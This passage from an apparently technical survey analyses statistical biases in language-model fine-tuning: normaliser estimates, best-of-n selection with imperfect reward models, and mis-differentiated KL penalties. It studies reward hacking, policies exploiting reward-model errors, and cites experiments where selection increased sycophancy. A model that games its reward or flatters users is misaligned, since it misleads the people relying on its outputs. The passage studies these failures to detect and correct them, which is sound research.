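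An answer's advantage is its reward minus V. A correct answer should have an advantage of 0.753 and a wrong one −0.247, but with the average estimate of V, 0.207, they get 0.793 and −0.207. Underestimating V overstates the advantage of every answer to the prompt by the same amount, so correct answers look better and wrong ones look less bad than they should.

A smaller beta makes the bias larger and the approximation worse, as this table for the same problem shows.

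| Beta | True soft value | Average estimate, N = 8 | Bias | Bias by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.247 | 0.207 | −0.040 | −0.043 |
| 0.2 | 0.551 | 0.366 | −0.185 | −0.099 |
| 0.125 | 0.713 | 0.440 | −0.273 | −0.070 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 0.57 | −0.43 | none |

As beta approaches zero, V approaches the best available reward, but the estimate approaches the best of the eight sampled rewards, which is 1 only if at least one attempt succeeds. If a learned reward model replaced the verifier, errors in its scores would push the estimate up because the exponential is convex, while the small sample would push it down because the logarithm is concave.

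### When the bias affects training

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, introduced A*-PO, which estimates V once for each prompt from eight answers and then trains on one new answer per prompt at a time. The loss is

(beta × log(policy probability / reference probability) − (reward − estimated V))².

V is the baseline, so an error in it cancels out of the expected gradient when the policy being updated also produced the answers. Brantley and colleagues use this cancellation in a proof for a simple class of policies, but the cancellation holds for any policy.

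A*-PO's experiments estimate V at a beta of 0.5, to make the estimate smoother, but train the policy at a beta of 0.001. For a problem with a 10% success rate, the soft value is 0.247 at a beta of 0.5 and 0.998 at 0.001, so the change in beta alone puts the estimate off by about 0.75. The bias of 0.04 from using only eight samples is small by comparison. The estimate works as a baseline that reduces the variance of the gradient, and does not need to be the correct soft value.

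On the MATH dataset, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with A*-PO scored 76.2% on the MATH500 test, compared with 74.4% for PPO and 73.2% for the group-relative method GRPO. Training took 11 hours, compared with about 20 for each of the others. When Brantley and colleagues varied N from 1 to 32 for the 3-billion-parameter model, the training reward rose almost steadily and test accuracy levelled off at about N = 8. Since the bias mostly cancels, the early gains more likely came from a more precise baseline, which made the updates less noisy.

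They also tried discarding prompts on which every reference answer was wrong. With N = 8, this cut training time by 28% and slightly raised accuracy. It also turns an underestimate into an overestimate on the prompts that remain. In the 10% example, where the true value is 0.247, the average estimate is 0.207 over all samples but 0.364 when at least one of the eight attempts succeeded.

The cancellation fails when training reuses old answers or answers from another model. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, train on exactly such a mixture. Their method, CBPO, keeps a growing store of demonstrations from a stronger model, answers from the reference policy, and answers from every earlier stage of training. It regresses each answer's log-probability on a fixed target:

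log(reference probability) + reward / beta − log(estimated Z).

The target does not depend on which model wrote the answer, so the same loss works for all the data. But if the estimate of log Z is too low, every target for that prompt is too high. Cheng and colleagues show that this adds a gradient error equal to twice the bias in log Z times the average of ∇log(probability) over the stored answers. That average is generally not zero when the current policy did not write the answers, so training raises the probability of the stored answers on average, whether or not they are correct.

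CBPO uses a beta of 0.2. At that value, with rewards of 0 or 1 and a prompt with a 10% success rate, the average estimate of log Z is too low by 0.93 with 8 reference samples and by 0.26 with 24. Cheng and colleagues prove an upper limit on the bias that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples, but with 24 samples the limit is about 41, which is far too loose to be useful here.

Training on the same reference answers used to estimate Z adds another error. A correct answer raises the estimate of Z for its prompt, which lowers that answer's own target. Leaving each answer out of the estimate used for its target removes this dependence. The bias from the logarithm remains and grows slightly, because each estimate uses one fewer sample.

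Cheng and colleagues varied the number of reference samples with Qwen3-1.7B while holding the training answers, the timing and the number of updates fixed. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Reference samples per prompt | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 42.36% | 66.52% |
| 16 | 44.15% | 69.09% |
| 24 | 44.56% | 68.72% |
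| 32 | 45.27% | 70.15% |

The accuracy gain of nearly 3 points is large compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.02 points at the default setting of 24. Because only the estimate of Z changed, this is better evidence than the A*-PO comparison that sampling error in a normaliser harms training. It still does not isolate the effect of bias, because more samples also reduce the random scatter of each estimate. CBPO freezes the estimate before training begins, so a prompt with an unlucky sample keeps its wrong target throughout.

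Generating more reference samples also leaves less computing power for training samples. With the total fixed at 40 answers per prompt, accuracy was 44.56% with 24 reference answers and 16 from the policy in training. It was 42.26% with 32 reference answers and 8 from the policy, and 37.23% with 8 reference answers and 32 from the policy. These runs also differed in when updates began and how often they happened, so the drop at 8 reference answers is not due to the noisier normaliser alone.

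## Choosing the best of n answers with an imperfect reward model

Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, so it needs neither an exponential nor an estimate of Z. The reward model's errors still bias the result even if they average zero, because an answer can win either by being good or by being overrated (the winner's curse).

### Why the winning score is too high

The maximum is a convex function of the scores. Take two sets of scores for the same n answers and average them answer by answer. No averaged score can exceed the average of the two maxima, because each score is at most the maximum of its own set. Jensen's inequality then gives

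E[highest score] ≥ highest expected score.

If the errors average zero, the right-hand side is the true reward of the best answer, so the highest score overstates it on average. If the answers are equally good and the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the highest score is on average 0.85 too high when n = 3 and 1.77 too high when n = 16. In simulations by Smith and Winkler (2007, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*), the overstatement shrinks as the true values move apart, because a clearly better option tends to win whatever the errors are.

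Answers to a real prompt differ in quality. Suppose their true rewards are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model adds an independent Gaussian error, also with variance 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 standard Gaussian draws averages 1.77, so the winner's score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Since the true reward and the error have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given score. The winner's true reward is therefore 1.25, and its score is 1.25 too high. In general, if true rewards have variance t, errors have variance v, and m is the expected maximum of n standard Gaussian draws,

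winner's true reward = m × t / √(t + v)

winner's error = m × v / √(t + v).

These are averages over many prompts and many samples of answers.

### An overstated score is not the same as a bad choice

The table extends the example to other values of n.

| n | Winner's score | Winner's true reward | Best true reward among the n answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
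| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.83 |

*Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomised experiments, separates the overstatement of the selected option from the loss from not selecting the best one. At n = 16, the overstatement is 1.25 and the loss is 0.52. Both grow with n, but so does the winner's true reward. A developer who trusts the scores will expect twice the real improvement, but drawing more answers is still worthwhile if generating them takes little compute.

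The true reward keeps growing here because the errors have thin tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a similar method, which keeps any answer that scores above a threshold, and assumes that the errors are independent of the true reward. If the true reward has no upper limit and the errors have thin enough tails, the average true reward of the selected answers grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true reward, this average eventually falls back to the average for unselected answers, because nearly every extreme score comes from an extreme error.

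### How the result depends on the highest scores

Many true rewards are bounded. A program passes its tests or fails them, for instance. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse this case by replacing each score with its quantile u, the fraction of the policy's answers to the prompt that score lower. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at quantile u. The highest of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n × uⁿ⁻¹ and

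expected true reward of the winner = ∫ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du, from u = 0 to 1.

This identity, which was already known, means that best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, and for large n only on the order at the very top. The chosen answer comes from the top 1% of scores 4% of the time at n = 4 and 47% of the time at n = 64.

Suppose an answer's true reward equals the quantile of its reward model score, except that answers in the top 1% have a true reward of 0. The reward model still ranks 98% of random pairs correctly. The expected true reward of the highest-scoring of n answers is 0.49 at n = 1 and rises to 0.81 at n = 10, then falls to 0.51 at n = 64 and 0.08 at n = 256.

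After n answers, an extra one changes the result only if it scores higher than the current best. Gui and colleagues show that the expected gain in true reward is a weighted average of the changes in Q, with weight uⁿ(1 − u), which peaks at u = n/(n + 1). The winner's expected true reward can therefore fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere, and this expected reward cannot change direction more often than Q does. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the developer can stop at the first n where another answer would not raise the expected true reward.

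A defect confined to the highest-scoring fraction d of answers can change the expected true reward by at most n × d times the range of rewards. At n = 64, a defect that affects one answer in 10,000 can therefore have little effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the related point that best-of-n only returns answers that the reference policy produces, so finding a rare exploit depends on its original probability and the number of draws. In the earlier example, the judge overrates bad answers, which make up 1% of the policy's output. KL-regularised training at a beta of 0.1 raised their share to 99.6%, while best-of-16 with the same judge would return a bad answer 15% of the time.

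### Which errors make extra answers harmful

Suppose half the answers are correct, with a true reward of 1, and the rest are wrong, with a true reward of 0. The reward model adds an independent error to each. A score of 5 can come from a correct answer with an error of 4 or a wrong answer with an error of 5, so the odds that the answer is correct are

density of the error at 4 / density of the error at 5.

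The table gives the resulting probabilities for Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1, Laplace errors (whose density falls exponentially), and Student-t errors (whose density falls more slowly, as a power of the error).

| Score | Gaussian | Laplace, scale 1 | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

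To reach the same score, a wrong answer needs one more unit of error than a correct one. With Gaussian errors, that extra unit becomes increasingly unlikely as the score rises, so the highest-scoring answers are almost certainly correct. With Laplace errors, the extra unit always divides the density by e, so the probability that the answer is correct stays at 73%. With Student-t errors, the densities at 19 and 20 are nearly equal, so an extreme score is almost no evidence that the answer is correct.

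Gui and colleagues proved that, for any bounded true reward with independent errors, the selected answer's true reward approaches the maximum as n grows if the errors are Gaussian, levels off below the maximum if they are Laplace, and returns to the policy's average if they are heavy-tailed. With heavy-tailed errors, some finite n is best if selection ever helps. When half the answers are correct and the errors have 3 degrees of freedom, they calculated that the best n is 11, whether the errors have a scale of 1 or 3.

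If even a tiny share of the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are Gaussian, the true reward of the chosen answer eventually falls back to the average as n grows, though possibly only at an enormous n. True reward that rises up to n = 256 may therefore still fall by n = 10,000.

Selection can also fail when the size of the reward model's errors depends on whether the answer is correct. Suppose half the answers are correct and scores are Gaussian, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for wrong ones. This could happen if some wrong answers are obviously wrong and others are very persuasive. The reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 81% of the time. But while 70% of answers scoring above 1.5 are correct, only 50% are correct above 2, 18% above 2.5 and 2% above 3. For large n, picking the highest-scoring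 answer is therefore worse than picking one at random, even though the errors in each group are Gaussian.

The logarithm of a Gaussian density falls as the square of the distance from the mean divided by twice the variance. At an extreme score s, a difference in variance changes the log-density in proportion to s², while a difference in true reward changes it only in proportion to s. Gui and colleagues proved that, as a result, the winner's true reward approaches that of the answers with the largest error variance. This helps if those are the best answers, but best-of-n converges on the worst answers if those have the largest error variance.

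### How often selection fails in experiments

Gui and colleagues first tested the theory on 162 simulated combinations of true reward, error distribution and correlation between score and true reward. For each combination, they drew 20,000 sets of up to 512 answers. They counted a decline only if the 95% interval for the drop from the peak to n = 512 excluded zero.

| Distribution of true reward | Peak, then decline | Still highest at n = 512 | Flat or unclear |
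| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Right or wrong | 28 | 7 | 19 |
| Gaussian | 17 | 31 | 6 |

With uniform rewards, all 24 declines came from the four heaviest-tailed error distributions, which produced a decline at every correlation tested. At higher correlations, the decline started at a larger n and was smaller. For the heaviest tail, the peak moved from n = 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to n = 32 at 0.95. Results for the lightest-tailed Student-t distribution, with 30 degrees of freedom, were still rising at n = 512, although the theory predicts an eventual return to the average. The total of 69 declines across all combinations is weak evidence about real reward models, because two thirds of the combinations used Student-t errors by design.

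In 12 further simulations, the variance of the error depended on the true reward. When the best answers had the noisiest scores, the winner's true reward was highest at n = 512 in every case. When the worst answers had the noisiest scores, the winner's true reward declined at larger n in four of six cases, and in one it fell below that of a randomly selected answer. One of the reward models in those four cases still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

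For a test on real answers, they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K. Four reward models scored the answers with and without the question. Accuracy clearly declined as n grew in only one of the 16 combinations of reward model, dataset and scoring method. When Tulu-3 8B scored MATH-500 answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8).

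An unfamiliar conversation format, rather than the missing question, may have caused much of the failure. To present the answer alone, the researchers had put it in the user's message instead of the assistant's. In a control experiment, they kept the usual format and replaced the question with a placeholder. The drop was then only 0.8 points, which is within sampling error.

They also analysed PPE, a public dataset with 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models. In six of the 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer. All six involved MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 points by n = 32. With three other reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, every increase in n lowered accuracy, by 7.6 to 17.1 points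 in total.

The six failing reward models ranked pairs of programs correctly only 39% to 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A standard accuracy test would also have caught these ordinary ranking failures. The failures also depended on which model generated the programs. The programs Eurus scored highest were 13 points better than average when Llama-3-8B generated them and 13 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did.

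The distribution of a reward model's scores does not show whether the model is at risk. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores one 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately Gaussian, which suggests that its errors also have thin tails. But they doubt that such errors are independent of the true reward, and even Gaussian errors do not prevent the problem if their variance is largest for bad answers. In the PPE data, using the spread of the top scores to predict which cases would benefit from a smaller n worked worse than chance.

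Declines are more common in other experiments. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) selected among up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and saw accuracy on GSM8K rise and then fall with each of three small reward models. With the best of these, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at n = 512. Gui and colleagues had also tested one of the other two, a Skywork model with 1 billion parameters, on GSM8K and found no clear decline up to n = 256. The two experiments used different policies and different limits on n, so whether selecting with a given reward model lowers accuracy can depend on the setting.

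### Is a decline inevitable?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the expected true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. They list four possible patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. The theorem is therefore weaker than their description of a rise followed by a fall as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n.

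The theorem is also too broad, since it covers every bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose answers are correct if their scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1%, and wrong otherwise. Accuracy is then 41% at n = 1, 63% at n = 3, 29% at n = 25 and 63% again at n = 100. The result from Gui and colleagues permits these two changes of direction because Q also changes direction twice, rising at the 50th percentile, falling at the 90th and rising again at the 99th.

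Mathematically, if the highest-scoring answers are worse than those just below them, raising n far enough will make the selected answers worse. The experiments suggest this happens for particular combinations of task, policy and reward model. However, the PPE data stop at n = 32, so they cannot rule out failures among rarer, higher-scoring answers.

### When selected answers become training data

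Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, so a developer can undo the damage from the reward model's errors by choosing a smaller n. Rejection sampling trains the policy on the selected answers, so choosing a smaller n afterwards no longer undoes the damage. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes rejection sampling as a nearly automated loop, in which the improved model can write the answers for another round.

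Repeating the procedure with the same reward model multiplies n. Let F(s) be the probability that one answer from the original policy scores below s. The best of 16 scores below s with probability F(s)¹⁶. If fine-tuning reproduces this distribution exactly, the best of 16 answers from the new policy scores below s with probability F(s)²⁵⁶, as if the developer had used best-of-256 from the start. A third round would correspond to n = 4,096.

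In the Gaussian example, a second round of selection raises the true reward further, to 2.00. In the example where the top 1% of answers are worthless, the second round lowers the true reward from 0.79 to 0.08. A developer who tested only the first round would see a large improvement and miss the drop.

Fine-tuning never copies the best-of-n distribution exactly. The network learns features that the winning answers share, such as length or a confident tone, and may use them on prompts where they don't help. It can also start to produce answers that the original policy almost never gave, which best-of-n alone cannot do.

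The evidence on how this selection affects behaviour is mixed. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments that fine-tuned models with known flaws on answers selected by an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Reward hacking fell in 13 of 20 runs, by an average of 6.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.263). But sycophancy tended to increase, which fits the earlier finding that reward models often score agreement with the user too highly.

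*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found no consistent sign of reward hacking after several rounds of DPO guided by a single reward model. Scores on GSM8K and on MMLU, a test of knowledge, barely changed, and truthfulness did not decline systematically, so the paper concludes that reward hacking did not drive the improvements. These benchmarks would detect a loss of general ability but might miss a drift towards flattery or padding.

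### Shrinking scores according to their reliability

The simplest correction for an overstated score is to move it towards the average:

adjusted score = average + reliability × (score − average),

where reliability is the variance of true rewards divided by the variance of scores. In the Gaussian example it is one half, which turns the winner's 2.50 into the correct 1.25. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a method for improving prompts by trial and error, applies this formula to the measured benefits of prompt changes. True benefits had an estimated standard deviation of 1.88 percentage points around an average of 1.02, while a typical measurement had a standard error of 3.05. The reliability is about 0.28, so a measured improvement of 6 points shrinks to 2.4.

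Shrinkage can improve the best-of-n choice only when some scores are more reliable than others, because equally reliable scores keep their order after shrinkage. Suppose true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1. One answer scores 3 with an error variance of 4, and another scores 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25. Their reliabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, so their adjusted scores are 0.6 and 1.2, and best-of-n selects the second answer.

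The reliabilities are hard to find. An experiment comes with a standard error, but a reward model gives a single number, and scoring the same answer again with a frozen model does not measure the error. The result also depends on the assumed distribution of true values. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) reduces this dependence by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor. In the paper's 2026 version, these factors can also allow for heavy-tailed true effects, so that a large real effect shrinks less. Neither version addresses errors whose variance depends on the true reward. With such errors, a very high score can indicate a bad answer, and no amount of shrinking towards the average can account for this.

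### Rescoring the winner with independent data

Another way to measure the winner's value is to select with one reward model and score the winner with a second one, trained on different comparisons. If the second model's errors average zero and are independent of the first's, its average score for the winner in the Gaussian example is the correct 1.25. But each model gets only part of the data, which makes both less accurate.

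Two reward models trained on separate data can still have correlated errors if they share the same judges or the same design. If half the error variance is common to both, the second model's average score for the winning answer is about 1.9.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that this problem can be severe. They constructed examples in which an accurate, stable model predicts arbitrarily large benefits that do not exist, even when it is evaluated with a separately trained model. This happens because both models share a bias, which arises when they are too simple or when training pulls uncertain predictions towards zero. They also simulated matching refugees to cities, with every matching policy producing the same employment rate. Standard model-based evaluation still predicted a gain of about 60%, within the range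 of 22% to 75% reported in published studies of real data.

Having experts or a reliable verifier measure the true rewards of a sample of winners would avoid the shared bias. But Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) point out in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* that even a perfect estimate of the winner's value doesn't produce a better winner. It only lets the developer notice that selection has failed. Using the second reward model to help choose the answer is a form of ensembling.

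### Limiting n or softening the choice

If the true reward declines beyond some n, the obvious correction is to cap n there. Gui and colleagues tested such a cap on the PPE data. They split the prompts in two and used one half to check whether the top eighth of answers by score were worse than average. If so, they chose the n that worked best on that half, and otherwise they kept n = 32. They measured accuracy on the other half.

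Compared with always using n = 32, the cap improved accuracy by 0.85 percentage points on average over all 65 cases and by 9.2 points in the six bad ones. An alternative that chose among the 32 answers at random, favouring higher ranks, did about as well, gaining 0.68 and 9.2 points. Both methods need true rewards for a sample of answers. The cap also provides no information about any n larger than the number of answers tested.

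HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, calculates the cap from the quantile identity. A developer collects answers with both reward-model scores and true rewards, converts the scores to quantiles, and solves for the n at which the derivative of the expected true reward is zero:

∫ Q(u) × (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The same approach can tune soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and returns one of them, chosen with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A small λ makes the choice nearly uniform. Raising λ helps as long as score and true reward are positively correlated among the answers being returned, so the best λ is the value at which that correlation reaches zero.

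Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and true reward in the top 5%. Once n reached about 50, soft best-of-n with the best λ earned roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In more realistic tests, they trained small reward models to imitate a larger one that served as the true reward, sometimes after corrupting 25% of the preference labels. Where the true reward peaked and then fell, HedgeTune found a setting near the peak. But HedgeTune solves for a zero derivative, so it may find a minimum or a lower peak if the curve has more than one turning point.

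They also introduced Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers, 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring one. Since μ need not be a whole number, a developer can adjust selection strength continuously. If scores are expressed as quantiles, the result is almost the same as the optimal policy under a KL penalty. When the two have the same average score, their KL divergences from the reference differ by at most 0.007. A developer can therefore try different values of beta, the strength of the KL penalty, without training a new policy for each. Best-of-Poisson does not by itself protect against reward-model errors, and in the experiments its true reward rose and fell much like that of best-of-n.

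### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Pessimistic methods try to avoid answers with the least trustworthy scores. Yu and colleagues describe one such method, Huang and colleagues' inference-time pessimism, which limits how far the distribution of selected answers can move from the reference policy. It uses the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than the KL divergence does. An answer's optimal probability then rises linearly with its score instead of exponentially. The method's performance does not decline as n grows, but Yu and colleagues report that it struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n, because it restrains good unusual answers as much as bad ones.

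Their own method, caution, penalises individual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers from the policy. The network predicts familiar answers well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its prediction error serves as a measure of uncertainty:

cautious score = reward-model score − λ × prediction error.

Training the network requires prompts and sampled answers but no labels, and the penalty takes about as much compute to calculate as the score. The next table compares selection by the reward model, by the penalty alone, and by both together. Each entry gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

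| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Yu and colleagues trained the network only on GSM8K, yet the penalty also reduced the decline on harder mathematics and on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning problems. On both, the penalty alone worked better than the penalty combined with the reward model. This makes it doubtful that the penalty works by identifying which scores are uncertain. It may work largely as a second reward model that gives higher scores to familiar-looking answers. In an example from the paper, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, while the highest-scoring answer with the penalty was short, correct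 and in the requested format.

That preference helps when most unusual answers are bad, but it would also penalize an unusual answer that was better than the rest. The best value of λ, the weight on the penalty, also varies. On GSM8K, in a separate set of runs, accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% with λ = 0.2 and 81.0% with λ = 0.8. On BigBench-Hard, the best option tested was to ignore the reward model, which a developer could discover only by checking some of the answers.

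## KL penalties estimated from samples

In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference model to exploit the reward model's errors. Several popular training programs estimate the KL divergence correctly from sampled answers but differentiate the estimate incorrectly. The resulting penalty can be weaker than intended, have no effect on average, or even push the policy away from the reference.

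### Three estimators of one divergence

Let r be the reference probability of a sampled answer or token divided by its policy probability. If r is 0.01, the policy produces it 100 times as often as the reference would, and if r is 10, a tenth as often. Most programs use one of three estimators, which John Schulman described in a widely read blog post:

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ × (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

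k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of the KL divergence, so its average over answers from the policy is exactly right. k3 adds r − 1 to it. The average of r is the sum, over all answers, of policy probability × (reference probability / policy probability). The policy probabilities cancel and the reference probabilities sum to 1, so r − 1 averages zero and k3 is also unbiased. k3 is never negative, because log r never exceeds r − 1. It usually varies less than k1 when the policy is close to the reference, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, warn that its variance can be infinite when the two differ a lot on rare answers. k2 is never negative either, but its average is generally not the KL divergence.

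Suppose the reference gives the short answer 80% of the time and the long one 20%, and the policy now gives each half the time. Then r is 1.6 for the short answer and 0.4 for the long one.

| Estimator | Value for the long answer | Value for the short answer | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k1 | 0.916 | −0.470 | 0.223 |
| k2 | 0.420 | 0.110 | 0.265 |
| k3 | 0.316 | 0.130 | 0.223 |

The true KL divergence is 0.223. For plotting it, k3 is the best choice because its two values are closest together. GRPO's designers also judged k3 by its value, citing its unbiasedness, when they chose it for the training loss, but training uses k3's gradient.

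### The two parts of the gradient

The policy's parameters affect both an answer's estimate k and its probability p, so the gradient of the average estimate has the two parts described earlier:

gradient = Σ p × ∇k + Σ k × ∇p = E[∇k] + E[k × ∇log p].

E[∇k] describes how the estimate for a given answer changes, and E[k × ∇log p] describes how often that answer appears.

The gradient of E[k], the expected value of the KL estimate, is the sum of E[∇k] and E[k × ∇log p]. If a program adds beta × k to the loss, automatic differentiation produces only the first term. If it subtracts beta × k from the reward, it treats k as a fixed number, and the policy gradient produces only the second term.

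This is a gradient error and not a Jensen gap, because no noisy estimate passes through a nonlinear function. Averaging more samples does not shrink it. Tang and Munos checked this on a problem with 100 possible answers, where they could calculate the exact gradient. As the number of samples grew, the error of a correct gradient estimate kept falling, while the errors from differentiating k1 and k3 levelled off.

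The reference is fixed, so the derivative of −log r is ∇log p and the derivative of r is −r × ∇log p. Every placement therefore multiplies each sampled answer's ∇log p by some weight. The table lists these weights, along with the example's average gradient for a single parameter that raises the log-odds of the long answer. A positive gradient means training lowers those log-odds, which moves the policy back towards the reference.

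| Estimator and placement | Weight on ∇log p | Average gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact KL divergence | | 0.347 |
| k1 in the reward | −log r | 0.347 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | −log r | 0.347 |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − r | 0.300 |
| k3 in the reward | r − 1 − log r | 0.047 |
| k3 in both | −log r | 0.347 |

k1 in the reward is correct because the half it leaves out, E[∇log p], is zero anyway. That same fact makes k1 in the loss useless, since there it is the only half left. The weight is 1 for every answer and the reference has dropped out of the calculation, so the penalty adds noise, in proportion to beta, and no restraint. k3 in both places is correct because its two weights add up to −log r.

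### What the k3 loss permits

GRPO popularised using k3 in the loss. This replaces the correct weight, −log r, with 1 − r. A positive weight lowers the sampled token's probability, and a negative one raises it.

| r | Policy probability compared with the reference | Correct weight | Weight from the k3 loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100 times as high | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | twice as high | 0.69 | 0.5 |
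| 1 | equal | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | half as high | −0.69 | −1 |
| 10 | a tenth as high | −2.3 | −9 |

As the policy's probability for a token rises further above the reference's, the correct weight keeps growing, but the k3 weight never exceeds 1. The penalty on that token is therefore at most beta, and any advantage larger than beta outweighs it.

Tang and Munos worked out where this leads. On average, differentiating k3 gives the gradient of the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, from the reference to the policy. If each answer is a single choice, the best policy under the swapped penalty is

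probability of an answer = beta × reference probability / (λ − reward),

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The exponential has gone. Take an answer that the reference gives once in a thousand times, with a reward of 2 where every other answer gets 0. At a beta of 0.5, the intended penalty would let its probability rise to 5%. The k3 loss lets it rise to 75%. If the high reward is a reward-model error, a rare exploit has become the usual response under a penalty that was supposed to keep it rare.

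The swapped penalty is sometimes stronger than the intended one. An answer with the same reward of 2 that the reference already gives 20% of the time reaches 81% under the k3 loss, compared with 93% under the intended penalty. The swapped divergence becomes very large if the policy stops giving an answer that the reference gives often, so it does more than the intended penalty to preserve common answers but less to restrain rare ones.

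Training with the k3 loss is nevertheless usually stable. The weight 1 − r always has the same sign as −log r, so the loss pulls the policy towards the reference. The two weights also nearly agree when r is close to 1, as it is in most training with a KL penalty. The very negative weights in the table matter less on average than their size suggests, because the policy samples a token with r = 10 only a tenth as often as the reference would.

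The k3 weights add variance. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 1% and the policy gives it 0.01%. The policy samples that token about once in 10,000 draws, and each time it does, the token gets a weight of −99. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the k3 weight equals the chi-squared divergence from the reference to the policy, which can be very large even when the KL divergence is modest.

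### Why k3 in the reward can push the wrong way

In the example, k3 in the reward pulled the policy back toward the reference with a gradient of 0.047 instead of 0.347. Shah and colleagues show that the average gradient from k3 in the reward is always the correct gradient minus the gradient of the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, summed over tokens. These two gradients are nearly equal when the policy is close to the reference, so little of the penalty remains there.

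Further from the reference, the difference can have the wrong sign. Suppose the policy gives the long answer only 10% of the time, half as often as the reference. The penalty should raise that probability. But k3 is never negative, so it penalizes every answer whose probability has changed in either direction. Here k3 is 0.307 for the long answer and 0.007 for the short one, so training makes the long answer even rarer. When its probability has fallen to 1%, k3 for the long answer is 16, and the average gradient in the wrong direction is almost six times as large as at 10%. k1 avoids this because it is negative for answers that have become too rare, which acts as a bonus.

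Shah and colleagues saw training collapses with k3 in the reward, which they attribute to k3's high bias and variance. This runaway probably contributed, though they did not test for it.

### Effects on later tokens

The KL divergence for a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Programs that put the penalty in the loss usually calculate and differentiate a separate penalty for each token. The resulting gradient for the whole answer is incomplete, even if each token's own gradient is right.

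Suppose the policy and the reference both begin an answer with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time. After "Yes" they agree exactly, but after "No" their continuations differ by a KL divergence of 3. The total divergence is 1.5, and the policy could reduce it by saying "No" less often. A token-level loss gives the opening word a weight of zero, because both models assign it the same probability (r = 1), so the loss acts only on the later tokens.

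The full gradient weights each token by everything that follows from it:

weight of token t = sum of −log r over token t and all later tokens.

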